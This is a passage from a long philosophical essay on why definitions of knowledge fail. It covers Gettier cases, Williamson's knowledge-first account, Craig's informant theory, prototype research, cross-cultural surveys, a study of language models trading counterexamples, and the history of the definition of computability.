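A defender of the definition will say that a truth does defeat the doctor's justification: an unknown virus is causing the symptoms. Zagzebski agrees that a strict enough condition would exclude the case. But for every false belief, some truth would undermine it, if only the truth that the belief is false. A condition requiring that no truth defeat the justification therefore guarantees by itself that the belief is true. If the condition is weaker than that, some false beliefs meet it, and the recipe can start from one of them.

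Zagzebski thinks that anyone who defines knowledge as true belief plus a further condition faces a dilemma: either the condition guarantees truth, or a false belief can meet it and the recipe works. Requiring a guarantee of truth threatens to leave people with almost no knowledge, although Hannon notes in *Knowledge, Concept of* that Laurence BonJour does require it of justification.

Zagzebski also mentions the opposite policy of making the gap between justification and truth so wide that luck stops mattering. Perhaps Plato, Spinoza, Kant and Hegel were all justified in believing their metaphysical theories, though most of those theories must be false. If one of them is true, someone might be willing to call it knowledge, even though the philosopher who believed it was right by luck. Anyone who says this has to accept Gettier's cases as knowledge too, and hardly anyone wants to.

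### Tying justification to truth

Zagzebski argues that a condition tying justification closely to truth still allows Gettier cases if it doesn't guarantee truth. Alvin Plantinga proposed such a condition, requiring that a person's faculties work properly, in an environment that suits them, according to a design aimed at truth. In Zagzebski's counterexample, a woman called Mary can recognize her husband in his usual chair from fifteen feet away in dim light, and is almost always right. One evening the man in the chair is her husband's brother, who she has good reason to think is in Australia. Her eyes are working as well as ever, but she makes a mistake. If her husband is on the other side of the room, where she can't see him, her belief that he is in the living room is true but isn't knowledge. This recipe for counterexamples works however rare such mistakes are, because it needs only one.

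Another way is to require a connection between the belief and the truth in the particular case, as Sosa does with apt belief, which is belief that is true because of the believer's competence. The competence can be fallible, so people don't need evidence that rules out every error. But a false belief can't be true because of competence, so the condition as a whole guarantees truth and the recipe for Gettier cases can't begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the causal theory, since a fact can't cause a belief unless it is a fact. Guaranteeing truth therefore leads to scepticism if the person's evidence has to provide the guarantee, but not if the definition itself requires a connection between the belief and the truth.

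The argument also has a gap. One possible further condition is that if the belief is true, it isn't true by luck. Mary's belief meets this condition when her husband is out, because it is false. When he is in the room, her belief is true by luck and no longer meets the condition. This condition therefore doesn't guarantee truth, yet the recipe can't produce a counterexample to it. Zagzebski avoids such cases by stipulating that the second accident must leave the person's justification unchanged. That is reasonable for most of the definitions philosophers had proposed, but it means the recipe refutes only those whose further condition is separate from how the belief comes to be true.

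A definition can escape the recipe and still be wrong. The causal theory escapes it but gets Barn County wrong, if Goldman was right that Henry doesn't know. Zagzebski suggests adding a clause about luck directly, but the clause has to specify which kind of luck. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone wins an encyclopedia in a raffle and corrects many misconceptions by reading it. The new beliefs are true thanks to a lucky ticket, but they are still knowledge. Restricting the clause to the kind of luck that prevents knowledge would make the definition circular. Zagzebski nevertheless offers her own definition of knowledge in a later chapter, *What is Knowledge?*

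### Why there may be no definition

Williamson begins with the failed definitions of knowledge since 1963, and adds that attempts to define meaning and causation had also failed. He infers that the next attempt will probably fail too, and that "bachelor", which can be defined, is an exception rather than a model for other words. Some concepts must in any case be primitive, or defining would never end.

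John Cook Wilson, professor of logic at Oxford from 1889 to 1915, had already rejected the demand for a definition of knowledge, and Longworth and Wimmer (2022) use his framework to develop four arguments that there can't be one. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, recalls reading Cook Wilson as a student and finding him eccentric and dogmatic. It struck Williamson at the time that each repair to the definition seemed to take it further from anything people could have in mind when they use the word "know". If speakers really had such a complicated definition in mind, they could hardly use the word.

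Forty years of failure is only moderate evidence that knowledge is primitive, and it fits other explanations. Weatherson suggests that the old definition may have been right and our intuitions about Smith wrong. According to *Knowledge and Explanation* (2020), Edward Craig took the same failures as a sign that the concept is complex and diffuse, which is nearly the opposite of primitive. Williamson therefore needs an argument that philosophers had no good reason to expect a definition.

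Williamson argues that even though knowledge requires truth, and probably belief, it is a fallacy to infer that something must make up the difference between true belief and knowledge. Philosophers expected to find a definition of knowledge because they made this inference. Everything red is coloured, but there is no independent condition that we can add to "coloured" to get "red". The only candidates are conditions like "red" itself, or "red if coloured". Similarly, every parent is an ancestor, but nobody thinks of a parent as an ancestor with some extra feature. Instead, we explain "ancestor" in terms of "parent", since your ancestors are the people you reach through a chain of parents.

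Williamson suggests that belief may depend on knowledge, writing that "mere believing is a kind of botched knowing." On this view, to believe something is roughly to treat it as if one knew it, for example by relying on it when deciding what to do.

These comparisons show that a necessary condition need not be one part of a definition, but they don't show that knowledge has no definition. Williamson also argues that knowing is a state of mind in the same full sense as hoping or fearing, whereas believing truly is not. Someone who believes truly that it is raining is in a state of mind, the belief, but the rain is a fact about the weather. Truth isn't a mental concept, so the concept of a justified true belief isn't purely mental either, and adding further conditions doesn't make it so. If the concept of knowing is purely mental, it must be a different concept.

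Williamson admits that even this argument does not rule out a formula that fits every case, and asks only what reason we have to expect one. He adds that a definition long enough to survive all the counterexamples would make it hard to understand why anyone cares about knowledge.

Many philosophers would deny that knowing is purely mental, because people can't always tell whether they know something. A well-informed citizen who hasn't yet heard that Lincoln is dead will think he knows that Lincoln is President, and he has no way of telling that he doesn't. Williamson answers that other mental states can be hidden from us too. You may sincerely think you don't care who wins a match, then find from your disappointment that you were hoping for the other result. This answers the objection well, but it gives an opponent little reason to accept that knowing is purely mental.

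### The most general factive attitude

A mental attitude is factive if one can have it only towards truths. You can't see that it is raining unless it is raining, or remember that it rained unless it did, but you can believe or fear that it is raining when it isn't. Williamson proposes that knowing is the most general factive mental state, the one you are in whenever you are in any of them. He compares it to being coloured, a property a thing has if it has any colour at all. If you know something, you know it in some particular way, such as by seeing or remembering it, but you can understand "know" without a complete list of these ways.

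He makes this precise by describing a class of verbs. A verb belongs to the class if it ascribes to someone an attitude to a proposition, describes a state rather than a process, guarantees that the proposition is true, and has a meaning that isn't built up from the meanings of parts. "She felt that the bone was broken" leaves open whether it was broken, so "feel" doesn't belong. "She could feel that the bone was broken" does not leave it open. Williamson treats "could feel" as a single unit of meaning, so it belongs. Two principles then govern "know":

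- "Know" belongs to the class.
- If V is any verb in the class, "S Vs that A" implies "S knows that A".

Only one meaning satisfies both principles, up to logical equivalence. Suppose a second verb, "schnow", also satisfies them. Since "know" belongs to the class, and "schnow" applies whenever any verb in the class applies, everyone who knows that A also schnows that A. By the same reasoning with the verbs swapped, everyone who schnows that A knows that A. The two verbs therefore apply in the same cases.

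The account would fail if "believe truly" belonged to the class, because every true belief would then be knowledge. Williamson excludes it because its meaning is built from "believe" and "true". This is fair, but it assumes that the meaning of "know" is not built up in a similar way. Someone who thinks that "know" means "have a justified true belief" will deny that "know" belongs to the class. The two principles describe knowledge precisely if it is primitive, but they aren't further evidence that it is.

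### Theorems and uses

A primitive concept can obey strict laws. Mathematicians, for instance, hold that sets with the same members are identical, and they don't derive this from a definition of "set". Logicians can also prove theorems about knowledge without defining it.

If every truth is knowable, then there is no truth that nobody ever knows. To see why, suppose that p is a truth nobody ever knows. Then "p is true and nobody ever knows p" is also a truth, so someone could know it. That person would know the first half, p. But people know only truths, so the second half would also be true and nobody would know p, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes only that knowledge requires truth and that whoever knows two things together knows each of them. Frederic Fitch published it in 1963, the year of Gettier's paper, and credited an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Alonzo Church.

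Another result concerns a clock with no marks on its face. Suppose that a person who glances at the minute hand can place it to within five minutes. If it points to 10 minutes past, she can't rule out any position from 5 to 15, so she knows that it is somewhere in that range. If it had pointed to 11, she couldn't have ruled out 16, and if it had pointed to 9, she couldn't have ruled out 4, so she knows this only if the hand is at exactly 10. Counting in whole minutes, there are eleven positions she can't rule out, and if they are equally likely, the probability on her evidence that she knows is only 1/11. With finer divisions it is smaller still. She can therefore know something although it is almost certain, on her own evidence, that she doesn't know it. Williamson also reports a proof that in any model that treats all positions on the dial alike, if the person learns something but not everything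 about where the hand is, she knows something without knowing that she knows it.

Williamson also uses knowledge to explain evidence and probability. He holds that a person's evidence is exactly what that person knows. On this view, "Jones owns a Ford" is not part of Smith's evidence, even if Smith reasonably believes it, because it is false and so Smith doesn't know it. His evidence does include the fact that Jones offered him a lift in a Ford. The probability of a hypothesis on someone's evidence is its probability given everything that person knows.

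A similar rule for assertion is that one should assert only what one knows. Michael Blome-Tillmann has used a knowledge standard to explain why courts are reluctant to admit purely statistical evidence that a person did something wrong. If 95 of the 100 people in a yard took part in a riot, each of the 100 very probably took part, but nobody knows on that basis that any particular person did.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no very straightforward argument for putting knowledge first, and the case for it depends largely on how well such explanations work. The theorems support Williamson less than the explanations do, because a philosopher can accept Fitch's proof and still hope to define knowledge.

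### Seeing, justification and monkeys

The most direct objection to Williamson's account is that people sometimes see that something is so without knowing it. Suppose you are looking at real rain but have strong, misleading evidence that you are hallucinating. You stop believing that it is raining, or go on believing it without justification, so you don't seem to know it. Williamson replies that you see the rain but don't see *that it is raining*. Someone who has never heard of chess can likewise watch a game of chess without seeing that it is chess.

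The distinction is real, but Turri argues in *Does Perceiving Entail Knowing?* that perceiving doesn't entail knowing, and that knowledge is therefore not the most general factive attitude. Barn County is a hard case for Williamson. Henry is looking at a real barn, so it is natural to say he sees that it is a barn. If he doesn't know that it is one, Williamson has to say that Henry sees a barn but doesn't see that it is one. This is consistent, but the main reason to describe Henry that way is that he lacks knowledge, so the case can't support the theory.

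Another objection is that Williamson's account doesn't mention justification, causes or reliability, although whether someone knows something clearly depends on all three. He suggests that some states require a particular origin. For example, you can't remember a storm unless the storm led to your memory in the right way, and having a proof is a factive mental state that involves a justification. Williamson presents this as a strategy, not a finished explanation. He adds that his rivals have a similar problem, since causal theorists have to explain why justification matters and justification theorists have to explain why causes do.

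Some philosophers also find it obvious that the concept of knowledge must be more complicated than that of belief, because knowledge requires more. Williamson replies with evidence from psychology. Children can attribute knowledge and ignorance to others before they can attribute true and false beliefs. In a 2019 experiment by Horschler, Santos and MacLean, rhesus monkeys watched a person see fruit go into one of two boxes. Then, while the person's view was blocked, either the fruit came out and went straight back in, or the box only opened and closed.

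When only the box had moved, the monkeys looked longer if the person reached for the wrong box than for the right one, which suggests surprise. When the fruit had moved, they didn't look longer. The person had a justified true belief about the fruit either way, so monkeys that kept track of beliefs should have reacted alike in both conditions. Williamson concludes that they were keeping track of knowledge, and in effect recognized a Gettier case. The experimenters think the monkeys attributed a simpler relation of awareness. Even if Williamson is right, the result concerns which states are easiest to recognize in others, and a state that is easy to recognize could still have a definition. An animal can recognize water without knowing what it consists of, though water has a chemical definition.

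### What the concept is for

Craig (1990) builds up the concept of knowledge from people's need for reliable informants instead of breaking it into parts. *The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) sets out the steps, which begin with an imagined small community whose members depend on each other for information. Someone who wants to know whether a tiger is coming needs to pick out a good informant, perhaps the person at the top of a tree. A good informant is likely enough to be right for the purpose at hand, honest, able to convince the person who asks, within reach, understandable, and recognizable as a good informant. Craig insists that these are not necessary and sufficient conditions. Typical good informants have all six features, but people still use the concept when some are missing.

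The concept becomes more like knowledge when people recommend informants to each other. Someone reliable enough for a casual question may not be when lives depend on the answer. A recommendation that is useful to everyone has to satisfy even a very demanding inquirer, who won't accept an informant who is right by luck, and this explains why we deny that Smith knows. People also stop caring whether the informant is within reach, and begin to apply the concept to themselves. The original situation still arises whenever someone needs to ask for directions, and Kusch and McKenna stress that this is not a story about prehistory.

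Craig can also explain why so many definitions of knowledge are nearly right. Good informants usually have beliefs that the facts caused, that come from reliable methods, that would have been different if the facts had been different, and that they can give reasons for. Each of these features inspired a definition, and each definition runs into counterexamples because it requires the feature in every case. Craig's approach is closer to Carnap's explication than to conceptual analysis, and he called his first paper on the subject "The Practical Explication of Knowledge".

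Critics point out that talk about knowledge has other uses. For example, calling someone a knower can signal that an inquiry is over. If two friends who know astronomy agree that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the Sun, neither is recommending Galileo as an informant. Kusch and McKenna concede the point about Galileo, but reply that a tool can have several functions, as a Swiss Army knife does. They think Craig's account is still the most fully developed, though they admit nobody has worked out the rival accounts in enough detail to compare them properly.

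Williamson objects instead that Craig starts from our need for true beliefs as if it were more basic than our need for knowledge. But Craig's starting point is easy to defend. As Plato observed, a true belief about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there just as well as knowledge. The traveller needs the concept of knowledge earlier, when deciding whom to ask.

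## The view that most concepts have no necessary and sufficient conditions

If most words lack definitions, as Williamson suspects, the failure to define "know" may have little to do with knowledge in particular. Philosophers might have done no better if they had spent the same decades trying to define "chair" or "weed".

### Games

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considered what board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests have in common. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses, patience has only one player, and ring-a-ring o' roses takes hardly any skill. Wittgenstein concluded that no feature runs through all games. They resemble each other as members of a family do, some in build and others in eye colour or walk, and he called this family resemblance. A simple example has four items with the features AB, BC,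 CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with the next, but no feature belongs to all four.

The philosopher Bernard Suits replied in *The Grasshopper* (1978) with a definition of playing a game. Players try to bring about some state of affairs, using only means that the rules allow. The rules forbid more efficient means, and the players accept the rules just because they make the activity possible. A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there by hand, but then he wouldn't be playing golf. The definition also covers the card game patience, and a professional poker player who no longer enjoys poker, because she still accepts the rules in order to play.

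Ring-a-ring o' roses is harder for Suits. The children sing and fall down, and it isn't clear what goal the rules make more difficult to reach. A defender can say that it is a kind of dance, but that corrects ordinary usage a little, as Carnap did with fish. Even so, Suits's definition comes much closer to succeeding than Wittgenstein's discussion suggests it would. Wittgenstein compared games for features such as amusement, competition and luck, while Suits looked at how the players' goal, means and rules are related, which is easy to miss when comparing games side by side.

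Even the definition of "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is open to doubt. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence mention the Pope, and a gay man who has lived with his partner for years. Both are unmarried men (assuming the couple haven't married), but neither seems to be a bachelor. One could reply that the Pope is a bachelor, and that saying so only sounds odd because people mostly use the word when talking about who is free to marry. I know of no test that would settle this.

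### Typical and untypical members

Wittgenstein relied on examples, but Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, collected data from 400 psychology students. The study used six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 members of each, ranging from obvious ones such as chairs to marginal ones such as telephones. Each student listed the attributes of one item from each category, with a minute and a half per item. Two judges then deleted attributes that were clearly false and credited each remaining attribute to any other item that clearly had it.

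Four of the six categories had a single attribute common to all 20 members, and the other two had none. Some of these common attributes would be little use in a definition. "You eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of bread.

Rosch and Mervis then measured how much each item resembled the rest of its category. An attribute shared by 12 pieces of furniture added 12 points to each one's score, so items with widely shared attributes scored highest. The scores closely matched earlier ratings of how good an example of its category each item was, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

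The results also suggest why people expect definitions to exist. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, but the five least typical had 2. For clothing, the numbers were 21 and 0. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks of cars, trucks and buses will feel sure that vehicles have a lot in common. Rosch and Mervis found that people remained sure of this even when they couldn't name an attribute without a counterexample.

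However, the experiment was not a thorough search for definitions. Students writing quickly will mention wheels and seats, but they are unlikely to think of anything like Suits's conditions, and the judges were not allowed to add their own attributes. Rosch and Mervis accepted that an ingenious philosopher could always invent a defining attribute. They also found that narrower categories, such as cars and chairs, had many more attributes common to all their members.

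Many psychologists adopted the prototype theory, which holds that a concept consists of features its members tend to have, and that something belongs if it has enough of them. Margolis and Laurence explain that this accounts for facts that definitions don't, such as that people are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, and make fewer mistakes about robins. Researchers have applied the same approach to the word "lie".

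But typical features often don't determine what falls under a concept. A typical grandmother has grey hair, wrinkles and glasses. Mrs Doubtfire, a man in disguise in the film of that name, looks like this but isn't a grandmother. The singer Tina Turner was a grandmother, though she didn't look like a typical one. Some psychologists therefore proposed that a concept has both a core, which determines what falls under it, and a set of typical features, which people use to recognize likely members quickly. The core of "grandmother" could then be an ordinary definition, "mother of a parent".

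Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, showed that a concept can have both a definition and typical members. They asked people to rate how good various numbers were as examples of an odd number. A whole number is odd if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, and no odd number meets that condition better than another. People still rated 3 as a better example than 447. So the fact that people rate some members of a concept as better examples than others can't prove that the concept has no definition.

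Disagreement about membership is better evidence. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether things belonged to categories, using 540 pairs such as "apple" and "fruit". The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about bookends, and on such in-between cases they often changed their own answers between sessions, which nobody who understands "odd" would do when asked whether 447 is odd.

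Even this does not show that there is no definition, because a definition can be vague about the same cases as the concept. People may hesitate over whether a boy of seventeen is a bachelor, but they will also hesitate over whether he is a man, so their hesitation is no objection to defining a bachelor as an unmarried man.

Luke Muehlhauser's *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws the stronger conclusion from this research that the brain doesn't store concepts as necessary and sufficient conditions, so philosophers have been looking for something that doesn't exist. The claim about the brain has some support. If people stored "convince" as "cause to believe", they should find "convince" harder to process than "believe", and according to Margolis and Laurence no experiment has shown that they do. But conditions can fit every case of a concept without being stored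 in anyone's head, as being H₂O does for water. The psychology does undermine the hope that philosophers can find a definition by introspection alone, as if they already knew it.

### Concepts as dispositions

In *The Failure of Analysis and the Nature of Concepts* (2015), the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes an account of what understanding a word is, if it isn't knowing the word's definition. He starts from the historical record, in a passage that the blog post *what made people think that we could* (2024) quotes at length. Many very able people devoted their careers to conceptual analysis in the twentieth century, and Huemer argues that if the project was ever going to succeed, it should have succeeded then.

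Huemer blames a theory of concepts derived from Locke, on which most concepts consist of simpler ones and a careful thinker can see how they fit together. He thinks instead that to understand a word is to be disposed to apply it in some circumstances and not in others. Children acquire these dispositions from examples and corrections, usually without hearing a definition. Adults can't inspect their dispositions directly, but can learn about them by considering cases. The podcast episode *Wittgensteinian View of Concepts (The Failure of Analysis)* quotes Huemer as calling this "activating the dispositions that constitute our understanding". Readers do this when they consider the case of Smith and the ten coins and find themselves unwilling to say that Smith knows.

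One short story can therefore outweigh a definition that had seemed obvious, because the reader's reaction to the story comes from the disposition itself, while the definition was only a theory about that disposition.

Huemer's account also predicts that most concepts can't be analysed, and colours show why. Imagine all the possible shades arranged so that similar ones are close together. "Orange" covers a region whose edges are determined by the habits of English speakers. "Red", "yellow" and "bright" cover other regions. To define "orange" using these other words, one would have to combine their regions into one with exactly the same edges as "orange". Nothing about the way people learn the words makes that likely. Situations in which someone might know something differ in many more ways than colours do, including how good the evidence is, how lucky the person was and what else could easily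 have happened. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a few other words could draw the edges of "know" exactly. The exceptions are words that people learn through a definition, such as "odd number".

One difficulty is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. A hunter may be disposed to call a good decoy a duck, but that doesn't make it one. Huemer can reply that what matters is how people would classify something if they knew the relevant facts. Philosophical examples are well suited to this, because the reader knows things that Smith doesn't. The reply won't satisfy Weatherson, who thinks even fully informed intuitions about Smith might be wrong.

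The argument also leaves close definitions possible, since it rules out only exact ones. With enough clauses, a definition could follow even a very irregular boundary as closely as one liked. It might be too long to be philosophically interesting, but it could still be accurate.

David Chalmers argues that a kind of conceptual analysis survives even if the search for definitions has failed. This kind of analysis, which comes from Carnap, describes how a concept applies across possible cases and doesn't have to summarize the pattern in a short formula. People's verdicts on cases then matter even more, so it is a problem if different people give different verdicts.

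### Whether people agree about Gettier cases

In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published a survey of students at Rutgers University that seemed to show this problem. Turri's *A conspicuous art* reproduces one of their stories. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that her Buick has been stolen, or that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

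About three quarters of the Western students answered that Bob only believes it. But 61% of the 23 students with family backgrounds in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh answered that he really knows it. If only Westerners shared Gettier's verdict, philosophers might have spent decades refining a description of their own culture's concept of knowledge.

The result has not held up. In 2015, Hamid Seyedsayamdost found no such cultural difference, and neither did Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan. The original sample was small, and the survey had no control story in which Bob plainly did know, so nobody could tell what the students would have said about an ordinary case.

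Machery, Stich and colleagues then tested Stich's own earlier finding in a much larger study, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*. They surveyed people at 24 sites in 17 languages and analysed answers from 2,230 of them. In their story, Paul's wife Mary hasn't come home. He phones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. The researchers excluded anyone who thought Paul's belief that his wife was in hospital was unjustified, because for them the story wasn't a Gettier case.

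They asked about Paul's knowledge in two ways. When people could choose between saying that Paul knew his wife was in hospital and saying that he only thought he knew, roughly 70% to 90% denied that he knew at 23 of the 24 sites. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, too few to support a firm conclusion. When asked simply whether or not he knew, most people in Britain, Brazil, China and South Korea said that he didn't, but most in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon said that he did.

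Machery and colleagues prefer the longer question because people sometimes say "he knew" when they mean only that he felt certain. This is reasonable, but the longer question also suggests that Paul might be mistaken about what he knows. The study had no matched control story to show how much difference that made.

People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with philosophers that Paul didn't know, and conscientious people were less likely to. If 80% of the least conscientious people denied that Paul knew, the model would predict that about 60% of the most conscientious did too. Nobody has a good explanation for this, or a reason to trust one group's verdict over the other's.

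The way a story is told also matters. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman wrote a story in which Katie leaves her pen on a table and takes a shower. A burglar steals the pen, but another burglar leaves an identical one in its place. Of the story's readers, 69% said that Katie really knows there is a pen on the table. Turri repeated the experiment with 28 people and got 57%.

Turri suspected that readers were missing the structure of such stories, and wrote one split across three screens. Robert puts a rare silver dollar on display in his library and tells his guests that there is one in the room. A thief has already taken it, but unknown to anyone, a carpenter dropped another such coin into the mortar of the fireplace two centuries ago. After each screen, readers had to say whether there was a silver dollar in the library. At the end, 89% said that Robert only thinks he knows. In a control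 version, the coin merely fell onto the rug, and 84% said that he really knows, so the screens and questions didn't make people deny knowledge in general. Still, ordinary readers needed quite a lot of help to reach the verdict that philosophers had called obvious.

Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tried to replicate a 2015 experiment by Turri and others that had found no significant difference between a Gettier case and ordinary knowledge. They used closely matched controls in 19 countries and territories. In their three stories, Darrel identifies an animal among others of a nearly identical species, Gerald sees a real barn among fakes, and Emma picks out a real diamond among imitations. Each story had an ordinary version with no lookalikes, a Gettier version, and a version in which the person mistakenly picks a lookalike. Every participant read all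 three stories, each in a different version. Of the 9,440 people who finished the survey, the researchers excluded nearly half, mostly for failing questions about what happened in the stories.

The table gives the percentage of participants who said that the person knew.

| Story | Ordinary version | Gettier version | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel and the animal | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald and the barn | 63% | 50% | 20% |
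| Emma and the diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 57% | 43% | 18% |

The odds of attributing knowledge were 1.86 times as high for the ordinary versions as for the Gettier versions. The researchers found essentially no variation between sites. The 2015 experiment had found an effect of about the same size, but its sample of 135 participants was too small to distinguish that effect from chance.

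Answers varied more between stories than between places. More people said that Darrel knew in his Gettier case than that Emma knew in her ordinary one. Hall and colleagues think that readers' impressions of the characters may partly explain this. All three stories also resemble Barn County, a case philosophers disagree about, so the even split over Gerald doesn't show that people would be evenly split over Smith.

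Together, the experiments give little support to the worry that only Western philosophers share Gettier's verdict, but they show that verdicts vary with the wording of the question and with details that no definition of knowledge mentions. A definition that gives a single answer about Gerald will contradict about half of the people asked. A philosopher who keeps adjusting a definition to fit such verdicts may be fitting it to noise.

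### Language models as analysts

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models find counterexamples and revise definitions thousands of times, much as philosophers had done over decades. They chose 20 concepts, including lying, knowing, consent, friend and game, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each. One copy of a model tried to find a counterexample, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the process repeated. In the longest runs, three models from different companies (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) took turns at random for 50 rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the results.

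The judge's ratings of accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95, as the models added special cases instead of finding a better idea. The share of counterexamples that the judge accepted as valid fell from 48% to 9%. Letting the models see all the earlier attempts made little difference.

Some of the counterexamples were good and others weren't. One model's counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game, and everyone accepted it. Another definition required a "neighbor" to be in close proximity, and a model's counterexample was a farming family whose nearest neighbors may live two miles away. The human raters and the judge rejected it because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

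To check the judge, Drucker and Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 counterexamples from early rounds of a separate experiment, in which Opus 4.5 played both roles. On average the humans accepted 32%, and the judge accepted 60%. For example, Opus counted children's make-believe without fixed rules as a game, but four of the five humans didn't. The humans also disagreed among themselves, including about whether a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again" is accusing the child. The judge agreed with the majority of the humans about as well as individual humans agreed with each other, so its ratings are somewhat informative, but the true share of valid counterexamples was probably lower than the share it accepted.

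The fall from 48% to 9% is better explained by the models' failure to find the remaining faults than by improvement in the definitions. If the definitions had kept getting better, their accuracy ratings should have kept rising, and they didn't. The ratings used a five-point scale, though, so they might have missed small improvements.

The first round supports this explanation. Every model in that round attacked the same definitions, which Drucker had written, so the definitions can't explain why the judge accepted 69% of the counterexamples from Opus 4.5 but only 48% of those from the mixed group. The difference may partly reflect a judge's preference for its own kind of counterexample, but it is also what one would expect if Opus was a better critic. A 95-word definition with a list of exceptions is harder to attack than an 11-word one, even if it is no more accurate, because the critic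 has to check each case against every clause.

The results therefore don't tell us whether these concepts have definitions. We would expect long lists of special cases if Huemer's account is right, but a model that adds an exception after each counterexample would produce them even for a concept with a neat definition that it had failed to find. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released more capable models, which may be better at both tasks. A useful next experiment would be to give the definitions from the fiftieth round to stronger models and to human philosophers, and see how quickly they find counterexamples.

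## Computability, a definition that held

The definition of computability that logicians settled on in the 1930s has never needed a list of exceptions. They looked for a definition because, without one, nobody could answer "no" to a question they were trying to settle.

### Hilbert's decision problem

In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted a method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", is provable. Truth tables provide such a method for formulas without "all" and "some". A person lists every combination of true and false for the parts of a formula and checks that the whole formula is true each time. Hilbert and Ackermann expected that a similar method existed for all of first-order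 logic.

The method had to be what logicians call effective. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions:

- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- It produces the result in a finite number of steps, if nobody makes a mistake.
- A person can carry it out with only paper and pencil, at least in principle.
- It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

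If the answer to Hilbert's question had been yes, someone could have proved it by writing the method down, and other mathematicians would have recognized it as effective, as they did with truth tables. But proving that the answer is no requires ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. The four conditions are too loose for such a proof because they don't explain what "ingenuity" means.

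### A definition that was too narrow

One precise class of computable functions was already familiar. The primitive recursive functions take whole numbers and give whole numbers. They start from very simple operations, such as adding one, and people build more of them by feeding one function's result into another, or by giving a function's value at 0 and a rule for getting each later value from the one before. Multiplication is an example:

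x × 0 = 0

x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x

Exponentiation repeats multiplication in the same way, and nearly every function in ordinary arithmetic is primitive recursive. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) quotes the logician Henk Barendregt as saying that for some time people thought the primitive recursive functions included all the intuitively computable ones.

Ackermann published a counterexample in 1928, and Rózsa Péter later found a simpler one:

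π(0, y) = y + 1

π(x + 1, 0) = π(x, 1)

π(x + 1, y + 1) = π(x, π(x + 1, y))

The third equation gives π(1, 1) = π(0, π(1, 0)). The second gives π(1, 0) = π(0, 1), which is 2, so π(1, 1) = π(0, 2) = 3. The calculation always ends, because each new pair of inputs has a smaller x, or the same x and a smaller y. But the values grow extremely fast. The function roughly doubles y when x is 2 and roughly raises 2 to the power y when x is 3, and π(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. Ackermann proved that his own function eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, so it can't be one of them.

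According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of the Ackermann and Péter functions*, Hilbert introduced the function in a 1925 lecture as part of an attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. Textbooks sometimes present it as the refutation of a proposed definition of computability, but primitive recursion is a failed definition mainly in hindsight. It was easy to repair by adding one operation, unbounded search, which looks for the smallest number with some property without fixing in advance how far to look. The result is the recursive functions, which logicians now identify with the computable ones, and nobody has had to add anything since.

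A diagonal argument also proves that primitive recursion is too narrow. Every primitive recursive function has a finite definition, so a person can mechanically list the definitions of all those with one input, as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Anyone can compute g(n) by finding the nth definition, working out its value at n and adding 1. But g differs from each fₙ at n, so it is not on the list, and is therefore computable but not primitive recursive.

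This argument fails if the list also contains partial functions, which have no value for some inputs because the calculation never ends. The function g can then be on the list, say as fₖ. At the input k, its definition requires fₖ(k) = fₖ(k) + 1, which no number satisfies, so the calculation never ends and there is no contradiction. The argument is therefore less dangerous than Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases, though it seems at first to work against any definition of computability whose instances a person can list.

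A critic could revive the argument if there were a mechanical method for first deleting every set of instructions that sometimes runs forever. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, considered a version of the argument about endless sequences of 0s and 1s and correctly concluded that no such method exists. The argument that had seemed to refute the definition thus proved a theorem about it.

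### Turing's human computer

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The English mathematician Alan Turing asked what such a person can possibly do while working by rote. The person writes symbols on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book. Using both dimensions of the paper is convenient but never essential, so Turing replaced it with a single long tape of squares. He then argued for several limits:

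- **Symbols.** The person uses finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ by so little ink that nobody could tell them apart.
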